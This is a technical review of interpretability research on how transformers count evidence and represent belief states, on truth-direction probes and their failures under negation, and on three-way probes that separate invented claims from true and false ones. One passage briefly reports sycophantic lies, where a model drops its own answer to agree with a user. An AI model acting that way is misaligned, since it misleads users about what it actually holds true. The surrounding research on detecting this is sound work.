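Small trained models do use the start token in this way. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) studies models trained to report how often each token occurs in a sequence. One model reached 99.9 percent accuracy on sequences of 10 tokens from an alphabet of 32, with two hidden units in the network after attention. The attention weight on the start token served as a proxy for the count. When the experimenters fed the network after attention artificial mixtures of vectors, its answer depended on the start token's share of the mixture, not on which other tokens the mixture contained. Without a start token, the comparable softmax model needed a different method, with at least one hidden unit for every token in the alphabet.

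*Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers* (2023) reports that a standard transformer failed to learn a similar task, counting the cells of one colour in a grid. If each matching cell had a weight of 1, adding up the weights would give the count. Softmax instead gives each of d matching cells a weight of 1/d, so the weights add up to 1 whatever d is. A variant called No-LayerNorm-Count scored 100 percent in all eight reported results.

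The mathematical limits on counting evidence depend on details of the network and its input. *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) considers sequences of zeros and ones. If the network has no information about position and every token can attend to every other, the output of attention depends only on the ratio of zeros to ones. Doubling both leaves the output unchanged, so the network cannot count. If the sequence also has a single start token, doubling the zeros and ones can change the output, because there is still only one start token.

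Even then, exact counting gets harder as the numbers grow. In the constructed example, going from 10 to 11 pieces of evidence lowers the second component from 0.091 to 0.083, but going from 100 to 101 lowers it only from 0.0099 to 0.0098. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) gives a construction that counts with one layer and one head. The network after attention has to turn a quantity proportional to 1/x back into x, and to do this precisely, its width must grow in proportion to the sequence length. A transformer of fixed size therefore cannot count accurately at every length by this method.

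This is a much weaker obstacle to separating the four states, because that requires only a rough total. A model that confuses 100 reports with 101 can still distinguish either number from zero.

Kozachinskiy (2025), in *The Counting Power of Transformers*, proved that transformers can also express any combination of polynomial inequalities on counts, which would include a limit on the Beta variance. Earlier results covered conditions built from linear inequalities, such as "s is at least three times r". These results show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them. The best evidence on that comes from small models trained on artificial data.

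### Tracking a state that keeps changing

Researchers who design the random process that generates the training data can calculate what an ideal observer, who applies Bayes' rule without error, would believe at every step. They can then look for those beliefs in the transformer. The task limits what such an experiment can show, because on some tasks an ideal observer does not need the total amount of evidence.

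Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used hidden Markov models, which are processes that move at random between unseen states and produce a token at each step. (These unseen states are unrelated to a transformer's hidden states.) The first process, Mess3, has three unseen states and three tokens. An ideal observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

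Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with hidden states of 64 numbers, to predict the next token. They used linear regression to predict the ideal observer's three probabilities from the last layer's hidden states, and the predicted points reproduced the fractal. The result held when they fitted the regression on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the pairing between sequences and beliefs, the predicted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the regression had not imposed the pattern itself.

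In Mess3, however, different beliefs generally give different predictions for the next token, and a network trained to predict tokens has to represent its predictions. In the second process, two beliefs can give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. The process produces two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third.

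The transformer gave such beliefs distinct representations. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between its representations of pairs of beliefs. The distances between the ideal observer's beliefs accounted for 95 percent of the variation in these measurements, while the distances between next-token predictions accounted for only 31 percent. The regression recovered the beliefs only when it used the hidden states of all the layers together.

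This result gives some reason to think that transformers can distinguish unknown claims from contested ones. Counts of (0, 0) and (8, 8) for a coin also give the same prediction for the next flip but lead to different predictions once that flip is seen, and here training on next-token prediction preserved a distinction of that kind. The result also suggests that a probe that reads one layer at a time could miss information that the network has.

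But neither process requires keeping a total of the evidence. In Mess3, the unseen state keeps changing, so old tokens become irrelevant. In the three-bit process, the observer needs to know the current place in the cycle and the recent bits. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the beliefs they read from it.

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer produces the Mess3 beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, with each step depending on the last, but attention processes all the earlier tokens at once. The trained network handled this in two stages. Attention first added a separate correction for each token:

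approximate belief = starting belief + sum over tokens of (belief given that token alone − starting belief)

The network after attention then adjusted the result to closely match the full Bayesian belief. The first stage matched this formula closely for a middle range of settings, and the match worsened gradually outside that range.

The corrections fade with distance. In one setting, each further step back multiplies a token's influence by 0.55. If the latest token counts as 1, all the tokens together add up to at most about 2.2, however long the sequence, so the effective amount of evidence soon stops growing. At other settings, the correct influence alternates between positive and negative. One head is not enough for this because attention weights cannot be negative. When the network had two heads, one handled the positive corrections and the other handled the negative ones.

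Adding corrections is a natural way to compute a net score, because corrections in opposite directions cancel. These models had no start token, and their task did not require them to track what had cancelled.

### Tracking the log-odds of a common cause

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, studied a task closer to weighing reports. Each item in a sequence consists of three tokens in random order, one for a cause and two for its effects. The cause is equally likely to be positive or negative, and each effect independently matches it with probability p, like a report from a witness of known reliability. There are three sets of tokens, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

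Each effect therefore moves the log-odds of the cause up or down by the same amount, λ = log(p/(1 − p)). With p = 0.8, a first positive effect raises the probability that the cause is positive from 0.5 to 0.8. The second effect raises it to 0.94 if it is positive, or returns it to 0.5 if it is negative. The log-odds are all the model needs to know about the cause to make predictions. It also needs to know which tokens have appeared, because that determines which kinds of token can still come.

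Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 two-layer transformers with 4,051 parameters each. In every model, the useful computation happened in one attention layer, which roughly averaged the two tokens, giving each a weight between 0.54 and 0.57 relative to a token seen alone. After this step, one direction in the space of hidden states showed whether the evidence was positive, negative or evenly split, but not how much evidence there was, so one positive effect gave the same reading as two.

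The count entered the calculation at the final normalisation. Part of each hidden state records which of the three kinds of token has appeared, using three vectors that add up to zero. The average of any two is therefore the third vector reversed and halved. This makes a hidden state that averages two tokens shorter than one based on a single token, so dividing by its length enlarges the belief reading more. Here normalisation turns more evidence into larger log-odds, whereas in the constructed example it could erase the amount of evidence.

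For one set of tokens per model, Mohammadpour and Franke never trained the model to predict the cause after both effects. The models still gave the right kind of answer for these tokens, but their log-odds fell short of 2λ because the hidden states shrank by only 67 percent of the usual amount.

They also tested whether the models use the belief reading. Adding one unit along that direction after a single effect shifted the log-odds of the cause by slightly less than λ. Adding the same amount after two effects shifted the log-odds more, by the factor that normalisation predicts. The predictions for the other effect changed consistently with those for the cause, as Bayes' rule requires.

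These models therefore hold direction and amount in different forms for part of the computation. They also distinguish no evidence from conflicting evidence, although both give log-odds of zero, because after two effects the hidden state points away from the direction for the cause token, the only kind of token still to come. But the amount can only be one or two, and it is tied to what comes next in the item. The steering changed the direction but not the amount, so it does not show what editing the amount separately would do.

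### Counting down the possibilities

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, found internal states that correlate more clearly with the amount of evidence, though on a task where several other quantities correlate with it too. They call their tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" because the exact probabilities are known and there are far too many cases to memorise. In the first task, each sequence has its own secret one-to-one matching between 20 inputs and 20 outputs. The model sees some of the pairs and must predict the output for a new input. After 4 pairs, 16 outputs remain equally likely, and after 12 pairs, 8 remain.

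The measure was entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 4 bits when 16 outputs are equally likely and 3 bits when 8 are. A six-layer transformer with 2.67 million parameters differed from the correct entropy by 0.003 bits on average, and by 0.007 bits in a separate comparison of architectures. A network of the same size without attention was off by 1.85 bits.

Agarwal and colleagues then examined the outputs of attention. After 100,000 training steps, the states with little uncertainty were clustered together. By 150,000 steps they had spread out along a smooth curve, ordered by entropy, and the model's predictions late in the sequence had improved. Since entropy in this task depends only on how many pairs the model has seen, the curve also orders the states by amount of evidence.

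It also orders them by position in the sequence, which the model can access directly. The experiment cannot distinguish between these three readings. The evidence also never conflicts, because each pair removes one possibility.

The task may only require the model to identify which outputs have already appeared, without counting. If the model gives those outputs very low scores and gives the rest equal scores, the final softmax divides the probability equally among the remaining outputs.

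Entropy would also be a poor way to tell unknown claims from contested ones, because the entropy of the next coin toss is 1 bit at both (0, 0) and (8, 8).

In the second task, the model reads the rules of a new hidden Markov model with five hidden states, followed by a sequence of its tokens. A transformer with 2.68 million parameters matched the ideal observer's entropy to within 0.000075 bits at the training length and 0.029 bits at 2.5 times that length. In the comparison of architectures, another transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.049 bits. As with Mess3, the ideal observer needs only the current probabilities of the hidden states, not a running total. In a third task, linear regression, the model made a prediction after exactly six examples, so the amount of evidence did not vary.

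### A task that does require the total

Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, trained a model on coin tosses. For each training sequence, they drew a coin's bias at random, with every bias equally likely, and then tossed it up to 511 times. They call a model trained on such two-step data a Bayes-filtered transformer because its best possible prediction is the Bayesian one. In this case, that prediction is the Beta mean, which depends on the total number of tosses whenever the numbers of heads and tails differ.

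To find out what the two-layer model had learned about the bias, Aswadi and colleagues had it extend a sequence by 450 tosses, generating each toss from all the ones before it. They recorded the share of ones in the completed sequence and repeated the process 1,000 times. The spread of these shares estimates the uncertainty about the bias implied by the model's predictions.

With no tosses to start from, the shares were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they were in training. After 32 tosses with 5 ones, they closely followed the correct Beta distribution, which has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06. For an ideal observer, the standard deviation would be 0.22 after (1, 1) and 0.05 after (50, 50). This method can therefore distinguish small and large amounts of balanced evidence, even though the next prediction is one half in both cases.

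Beliefs that differ in this way can still give the same prediction. Aswadi and colleagues give a regression example in which two sets of beliefs have the same average and the same best guess, but one spreads its probability around that guess while the other puts most of it on two distinct alternatives.

Their coin experiment shows that the amount of evidence affects the model's predictions in the right way. It does not show that the model stores the amount separately, because they examined only generated tosses, not hidden states. The first component of the constructed example, with double weight on the start token, is enough to produce every prediction. A transformer can recalculate that component from the whole sequence each time it generates a toss, so it does not have to store both the direction and the amount. A recurrent network would have to store both, because it passes one summary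 from each step to the next.

Whether the total matters also depends on how varied the training data is. In further experiments, Aswadi and colleagues trained models on urns containing balls of 12 colours. A model that had seen only 8 different urns behaved like an observer who knew that no others existed. Models trained on more urns came closer to an observer who considers every mixture of colours possible. With 32 urns, the model at first resembled the observer who considers every mixture possible, and later resembled the one who knew that only the training urns existed.

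Similarly, a model trained only on the two possible coins in Griffin and Tversky's experiment would need only s − r. Some problems in ordinary text probably require the total and others do not, so these small experiments do not settle what a large language model would learn from it.

### What later training keeps

Chatbots go through more training after they learn to predict text, usually on examples of good answers or with rewards. A reward for correct true-or-false answers depends on the direction of the model's belief but may not depend on the amount of evidence. If the original model separated the two, this training could remove the distinction.

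Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, tested what happens to information that doesn't affect the reward. They trained four-layer transformers on hidden Markov models whose unseen state had two parts. They then rewarded the transformers only for answers that matched the first part, and measured whether a linear probe could still read the second part, whether the answers still depended on it, and how much of the variation in the transformers' hidden states it accounted for.

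They distinguish three possible outcomes. Information is erased if the probe can no longer read it, rerouted if the probe can read it but the answers no longer depend on it, and rescaled if it is readable and still used but accounts for less of the variation. A researcher who measured only the amount of variation could mistake rerouting or rescaling for erasure.

The information mostly survived. In every transformer trained without weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's parameters, the part that affected the next token stayed at least 90 percent as readable as before. How much the models used the information depended on the kind of training. Training on example answers cut the answers' dependence on the ignored information to 15 percent of its original level, while the part that affected the next token stayed 98 percent as readable. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for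 departing from the original model's predictions reached the same reward and left the dependence at 100 percent.

Some of the ignored information affected neither the reward nor the next token and mattered only for later tokens. In this way it resembles the amount of evidence behind an evenly balanced belief about a coin. Ignored information of this kind was more fragile, and between 57 and 100 percent of its readability survived ordinary training. Li and colleagues reduced that to about 1 percent or less by training with strong weight decay for ten times as many steps. When they also penalized departures from the original model, 64 percent survived the same training.

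They also compared three open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, before and after their developers trained them further. Each model read tokens from a hidden Markov model it had not seen before. A probe could still read the ideal observer's beliefs after the further training, and its R² (the share of variation it explains) changed by at most 0.05. For the information that mattered only for later tokens, R² changed by at most 0.06, with three exceptions in the smallest model. These results make it reasonable to look for the amount of evidence in finished chatbots as well as in models that have only learned to predict text, although none of these experiments measured it.

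Such a search can easily miss information that has been scaled down. Li and colleagues shrank the ignored part of an exactly represented belief to 3 percent of its size, without removing any information. An ordinary linear probe still explained 95 percent of the variation in that part, but a probe that penalized large weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, explained only 14 percent.

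## Truth directions: what probes show about which way a model leans

Most research on belief inside language models has looked for truth directions, the directions along which true and false statements separate. A claim's position along such a direction may show which way the model leans. Researchers have found truth directions in many models, but they disagree about how general these are and whether they track truth or something that usually accompanies truth.

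### How to find a truth direction

The usual starting point is a set of statements whose truth nobody disputes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built theirs from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", with some gaps filled correctly and others not. They ran the statements through Llama 2 models and recorded the hidden state at or near the closing full stop, by which point the model has read the whole sentence. Their method takes the difference between two averages:

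θ = average hidden state of true statements − average hidden state of false statements

The probe scores a new statement by multiplying each number in the statement's hidden state by the matching number in θ and adding the results. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, so the score has the form of log-odds.

Logistic regression, the more common method, finds the weights that best predict the labels. If another feature overlaps with truth, the fitted direction may tilt away from that feature, which improves classification but makes the direction a worse estimate of how the model represents truth. In larger models, logistic regression and the difference of means were about equally accurate, but steering with the difference of means usually had more effect.

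Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, did without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), makes two copies of a yes-no question and answers one "Yes" and the other "No". The probe gives each copy a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". To stop the probe from simply detecting the last word, the method first subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and does the same for "No". It then looks for the weights that minimise

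(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises the probe if the two probabilities do not add up to one. The second penalises probabilities near one half, since the probe could otherwise satisfy the first term by assigning one half to every statement.

### Early results and the problem of negation

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while CCS stayed above 80 percent. CCS was less accurate on GPT-J (61.7 percent), the only model they tested with the same left-to-right design as current chatbots.

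Azaria and Mitchell then trained small neural networks on labelled statements and also got high accuracy, but accuracy fell when Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negated sentences. Marks and Tegmark suggested that this may happen because a model represents how closely two things are associated, as Beijing and China are. Close association goes with truth in sentences without "not", but a probe that relies on it would also classify "Beijing is not in China" as true.

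As expected, training on statements together with their opposites made probes less dependent on association. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained on "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences were more than 95 percent accurate on Spanish translations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares this result with a classifier that uses only the wording, which scored 49 percent, about the same as guessing. But when the training set contained only "larger than" sentences, the published probes correctly classified 7 percent of "smaller than" sentences in the 13-billion model and 55 percent in the 70-billion model.

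Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, described the problem with two directions. In their model,

hidden state ≈ topic average + τ × G + τ × p × P

where τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. G is a general truth direction. P depends on negation: among affirmative statements, the true ones lie further along it than the false ones, but among negated statements the order is reversed.

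This explains the failures on negation. A difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction G + P, but true and false negated statements differ along G − P. The dot product of these two directions is |G|² − |P|², so the probe works on negated statements if G is longer than P, does no better than chance if they are equally long, and reverses true and false if P is longer.

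All three cases occur within one network. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative sentences misclassified nearly all negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a similar model, G and P each explained about a third of the variation related to truth. In the middle layers G dominated, and the probes worked on both kinds of sentence. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the pair of directions is a stage in the model's processing.

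The negation failure is therefore a good objection to particular probes, but it does not show that models lack a representation of truth. *Represented but misread* (2026) shows this in two base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots. Probes trained on simple statements ranked false negated statements above true ones, but other probes separated the two perfectly. One of the models, Apertus, also tended to get negated statements backwards in its answers, which further training corrected.

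### How far one direction reaches

According to the summary in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026), Orgad and colleagues found that probes transfer between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual question, but not between very different ones. They concluded that models have several notions of truthfulness. The limited transfer may be partly due to the training data. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) warns that a probe trained on one or a few datasets can pick up their quirks, and its probes transferred much better when trained on more than 40 datasets.

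*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked on the others. They scored close to chance on sycophantic lies, where the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. Two datasets may therefore share a direction even if a probe trained on one fails on the other, because the training data may not have isolated that direction.

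The shared direction worked poorly for steering. Ying and colleagues added various directions to the hidden states of a smaller Llama model and measured how strongly it preferred correct answers to incorrect ones. Directions specific to one kind of statement usually strengthened this preference slightly, while the shared direction weakened it. A direction that shows which way a model leans may therefore not be one the model uses to produce its answers.

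Claims that require counting are a harder test, and an important one if a verdict depends on a tally of evidence. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on lists of two cities, which a model can check without really counting, scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the direction. For simple facts, the new direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question.

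These models had 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Marks and Tegmark found better transfer in larger models, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports consistent truth directions only in more capable models.

### Truth or what people commonly say

A language model learns from what people write, so a truth direction might only measure how plausible a sentence is as text. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text that ended in a very likely word or an unlikely one. These probes did worse than chance at telling some true statements from false ones, especially when the statements were negated. In negated translations, truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89, because the most likely word after "does not mean" is often the correct translation, which makes the statement false. Probes trained for truth could classify such sentences, so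 they were measuring more than plausibility.

When Marks and Tegmark steered the 13-billion-parameter model by adding the direction from a truth probe, its verdicts on false translations moved 85 percent of the way to its verdicts on true ones. Adding the direction from the likely-text probe moved them 70 percent of the way, which Marks and Tegmark could not explain. A direction can therefore affect a model's verdicts without being a good representation of truth.

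It is harder to test whether the direction represents truth or common belief. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, for which the two coincide, and acknowledge that they cannot tell them apart. The difference matters most for disputed claims, where the popular view may not be the better-supported one.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues explain how the direction might arise, and their explanation makes this worry more serious. They propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects a falsehood early in a text can then predict the rest better, because more falsehoods are likely to follow.

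Researchers trained small transformers on sequences of two facts, such as a country and its capital followed by a person and a nationality. In each sequence, either both facts were correct or the second half of each fact was random. In one experiment, with 99 percent of the sequences correct, the network memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, but a linear representation of truth appeared only after about 7,500. At about that time, the network also became less confident of the correct second fact when the first was wrong.

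The mechanism depends on normalisation. Attention averages the vectors for the subject and its attribute, which partly cancel when the subject and attribute belong together, so a true pair leaves a shorter vector than a false one. Before normalisation, no linear boundary separates true pairs from false ones. Normalisation divides each vector by its length, which makes the two groups separable and enlarges the rest of a true pair's vector, making the next prediction more confident.

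Llama 3 8B, a larger model, behaved as the account predicts. It gave the correct answer about 4.6 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones, and steering it towards "true" tended to restore some of that probability. The evidence from real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that pairs of "certain-false" events occur in the same news article about twice as often as expected by chance, but these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would therefore count as containing a false event.

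In this account, "true" means matching the attribute that usually accompanies a subject in the training data, so a popular misconception would count as true. The small networks were also trained with only one standard attribute per subject, so they never had to represent a subject on which sources were divided.

### How context moves the reading

The studies above mostly concern facts a model learned in training. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether evidence in the prompt moves a claim along the truth direction. Each prompt gave one or more premises, labelled "correct" or "incorrect", and then a hypothesis.

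One dataset used school science questions. For example, the premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there support the answer that New York's days are shortest in December, and contradict the answer that they are shortest in June. The other used descriptions of pictures that the model could not see. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" supports "The children are wet".

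Schouten and colleagues trained some probes on prompts without premises and others on prompts with premises labelled correct. The table gives the average readings of their most accurate logistic regression probes on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The readings without a premise are averages over both supported and contradicted hypotheses.

| Dataset and probe training | Supported, premise "correct" | Supported, premise "incorrect" | No premise | Contradicted, premise "incorrect" | Contradicted, premise "correct" |
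|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, trained without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Science, trained with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Pictures, trained without premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Pictures, trained with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Evidence in the prompt changes the reading, even for probes trained without premises. In the science questions, the supported answer is also the right one, so some of the gap between supported and contradicted answers may come from what the model learned in training. The fairest comparison is between premises labelled correct and premises labelled incorrect. Switching the label changed the reading for supported answers by 19 points with one probe and 32 with the other.

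Schouten and colleagues measured several kinds of error. The simplest is a shift in the wrong direction, as when a supporting premise lowers the reading. Two others are shifts caused by random characters or unrelated statements, which should have no effect. For the science probe trained without premises, random characters moved the reading 1.04 times as far as the relevant premise did, and unrelated statements moved it 0.90 times as far. Training with premises roughly halved both errors. A change in a single reading is therefore weak evidence that the model has taken a report into account.

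The remaining two errors concern premises labelled incorrect. A model could accept the label, in which case a supporting premise should not raise the probe's reading, or rely on its own judgement of the premise, in which case the label should make no difference. Each error score measures departures from one of these policies, and a probe can score zero on both only if the premise has no effect.

On the science questions, the readings came closer to matching the label. On the pictures, the label made little difference, even though the model was not given the picture and so had no independent evidence against the label. The probes there probably responded to the content of the premise and very little to the word "incorrect". In the later layers of OLMo, another model, instruction training made the readings depend more on the label.

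Schouten and colleagues also looked for a layer where the probe was unaffected by the premises but still classified hypotheses better than chance, and found none. Such a layer would have represented the model's prior belief separately from the new evidence.

Their last experiment directly changed the hidden states of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. They took premises labelled correct and, in layers 8 to 14, moved the hidden states at the label and the following full stop towards "false" by the distance between the average true and false statements. They then measured the hypothesis's probability along the same direction. Hypotheses that the premises supported became less probable and those they contradicted became more probable, as expected if the model now treated the premises as false. The largest change was a fall of about ten percentage points.

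This experiment is the best evidence that a truth direction carries evidence from one statement to another. If the premise's position along the direction were only a by-product, moving it would have had no effect. The effect was small, which suggests that the direction carries only part of the evidence. The experiment measured the effect on another internal reading, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers would change.

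None of the prompts combined supporting and opposing premises. The results are therefore equally consistent with a model that keeps only the net score, s − r, and one that also keeps the total, s + r, somewhere off the truth direction.

### What a reading near the middle means

A probe reading of 0.5 on a claim may mean that the model has no evidence about it, or that it has strong evidence on both sides. The probe may also fit this kind of claim badly and return values near 0.5 whatever the model represents.

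CCS shows how the first two cases can merge. It combines its two probabilities into a single reading:

reading = (p⁺ + 1 − p⁻)/2

The reading is 0.5 whether "Yes" and "No" both get 0.9 or both get 0.1. The first pattern resembles a contested claim, with much support for each answer, and the second resembles an unknown one. The average hides this difference, and training makes the probe less likely to detect it, because the first term of the loss penalises any pair that doesn't add up to one.

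Other linear probes lose information in a similar way. A probe measures hidden states along only one direction, so two states can be far apart and still get the same score if their difference is perpendicular to that direction. A model could encode the amount of evidence in these perpendicular directions without affecting the probe's truth score.

The midpoint's position also depends on the data. Researchers often subtract the average hidden state of a dataset before applying a probe, which puts the average statement at zero. Suppose true statements lie at +1 and false ones at −1. With equal numbers of each, a claim halfway between them scores 0. If 80 percent of the statements are true, the average is +0.6, and the same claim scores −0.6, although the model has not changed.

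The distance from the midpoint is no easier to interpret as confidence. Doubling a probe's weights turns a reading of 0.73 into 0.88 without changing the order of any two claims. Schouten and colleagues rescaled their probes so that readings without premises had the same spread for each method. This made the methods comparable, but it means that 0.78 in the table is not the model's own probability. CCS favours extreme values by design. If the model's real probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, outputs matching them would add 0.09 to the probe's loss, while outputs of 0.95 and 0.05 would add only 0.0025.

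Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, warn that CCS scores are not probabilities in the classical sense and that an under-trained probe can give values near 0.5. They applied CCS to pairs of opposed statements, one harmful and one safe, in 16 models. Their contradiction index estimates the probability that a model either accepts both statements or rejects both. The index can reveal an inconsistency that an average would hide, but it does not distinguish accepting both statements from rejecting both. Readings of 0.85 and 0.88 give an index of about 0.77, and so do readings of 0.15 and 0.12.

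When a probe gives a middling reading for a claim, the easiest explanation to check is that the probe fits poorly. If it gives clear readings for settled claims of the same form and difficulty, the middling reading probably reflects something in the model. Distinguishing no evidence from balanced evidence requires a second measurement, such as a three-way probe with a separate class for claims the model has no information about.

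## Unknown claims: is lack of knowledge represented apart from falsehood?

A probe trained only on true and false statements has no category for claims the model has no information about. It compares a single score with a threshold, so it classifies every hidden state as true or false. Its label for an unknown claim may have little to do with evidence.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this with sentences such as "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago", in which both names are invented. They applied a difference-of-means probe to the same layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The probe classified 66 percent of such sentences as false in the base model and 79 percent as true in the chat version.

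An obvious remedy is to let the probe decline when a score is not typical of either class. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did this with conformal prediction, which uses labelled statements held back from training to judge how unusual a new score is. For each candidate label, they calculated

nonconformity = e^(−y × score)

where y is 1 for "true" and −1 for "false". The value is high when the score lies far on the wrong side for that label. The method rules out a label if no more than about a tenth of the held-back statements have a value at least as high. If exactly one label survives, the probe returns it. Otherwise the statement counts as "neither".

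For a two-way probe, this only adds a band around the midpoint, and the probe recognises unknown claims as "neither" only if they score inside the band. Across 16 models and three subjects, at most 42 percent of the invented claims did, and in one case only 2 percent.

### Training a third class

The first version of the paper lists five assumptions behind earlier probes that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad consider flawed:

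- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale.
- The model has retained every fact that the researchers know.
- The probe's scores are calibrated probabilities.
- Every statement is either true or false.
- The last token holds the information about truth.

The second assumption matters most for unknown claims. Researchers can look up the claim that Bissau is in Congo and label it "false". If the model never learned where Bissau is, that label describes the researchers' knowledge, not the model's, and the probe has to fit it using some other feature of the sentence.

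Their alternative, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), has separate classifiers for "true", "false" and "neither". Multiple-instance learning is a way of training on groups of items when only the group has a label. Here the group is a sentence and the items are the hidden states of its tokens. Training each classifier takes three steps:

1. A first linear classifier treats every token as negative in sentences outside its class. In a sentence of n tokens inside its class, it assumes that at least one token is positive, which would give an average label of (2 − n)/n, or −0.8 for ten tokens.
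2. The method scores the tokens of the sentences inside the class. It keeps the highest-scoring ones as positive examples, provided they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
3. A second linear classifier learns to separate these tokens from all the others.

A softmax then turns the three classifiers' rescaled scores into probabilities. The last step is conformal prediction, and the probe abstains if this step does not yield a single label. "Neither" and "abstain" are therefore different outcomes, unlike in the two-way probe.

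For the "neither" statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad needed names that no model could have learned about. They broke real names into short runs of letters, counted how often one run follows another, and generated new names with the same statistics. They discarded any that turned up in databases or web searches, which left 219 of 500 generated city names. They then paired the remaining names at random to make statements about cities, drugs and word meanings, about half of them negated.

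With the third class, sAwMIL labelled 94 to 100 percent of the invented claims "neither" in every model and subject. For the claims about invented cities, the table compares sAwMIL with the two-way probe and direct questioning. In the direct questioning results, "neither" combines the options "I do not have sufficient knowledge" and "The statement is too ambiguous".

| Model | Two-way probe: true | Two-way probe: false | Two-way probe: neither | Direct question: neither | sAwMIL: neither |
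|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 7% | 66% | 27% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat | 79% | 19% | 2% | 49% | 98% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, base | 21% | 48% | 30% | 49% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, chat | 38% | 59% | 3% | 71% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, chat | 62% | 24% | 14% | 37% | 99% |
| Bio-Medical Llama 3 8B, chat | 34% | 23% | 42% | 0% | 100% |

The base Gemma model's high figure for direct questions is misleading, because the model also answered "neither" for about 40 percent of the claims about real cities. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 14B never answered "neither" for those claims, so its answers reflect some of the distinction.

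Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad summarise performance on all three classes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. With abstentions excluded, sAwMIL scored 0.98 to 1.00 on cities, 0.83 to 0.88 on drugs and 0.83 to 0.93 on definitions. The chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B did best on definitions, while the chat version of Gemma 7B scored lowest on both drugs and definitions. With abstentions counted, probes trained on definitions averaged 0.90 on cities and 0.72 on drugs. Probes trained on cities transferred less well, averaging about 0.63 on the other two subjects.

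### What the third class detects

These results show that hidden states distinguish claims about invented things from both true and false claims about real ones. It's less clear that this difference reflects how much evidence the model has, because the same results would follow if the hidden states encoded only that a name was unfamiliar.

The signal's position favours the simpler explanation. In the first version of the paper, the "neither" classifier sometimes responded to the name "Staakess", before the sentence had claimed anything about the city. It also often worked well in earlier layers than the other two classifiers did. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad suggest that early layers may be sensitive to rare or unfamiliar combinations of tokens.

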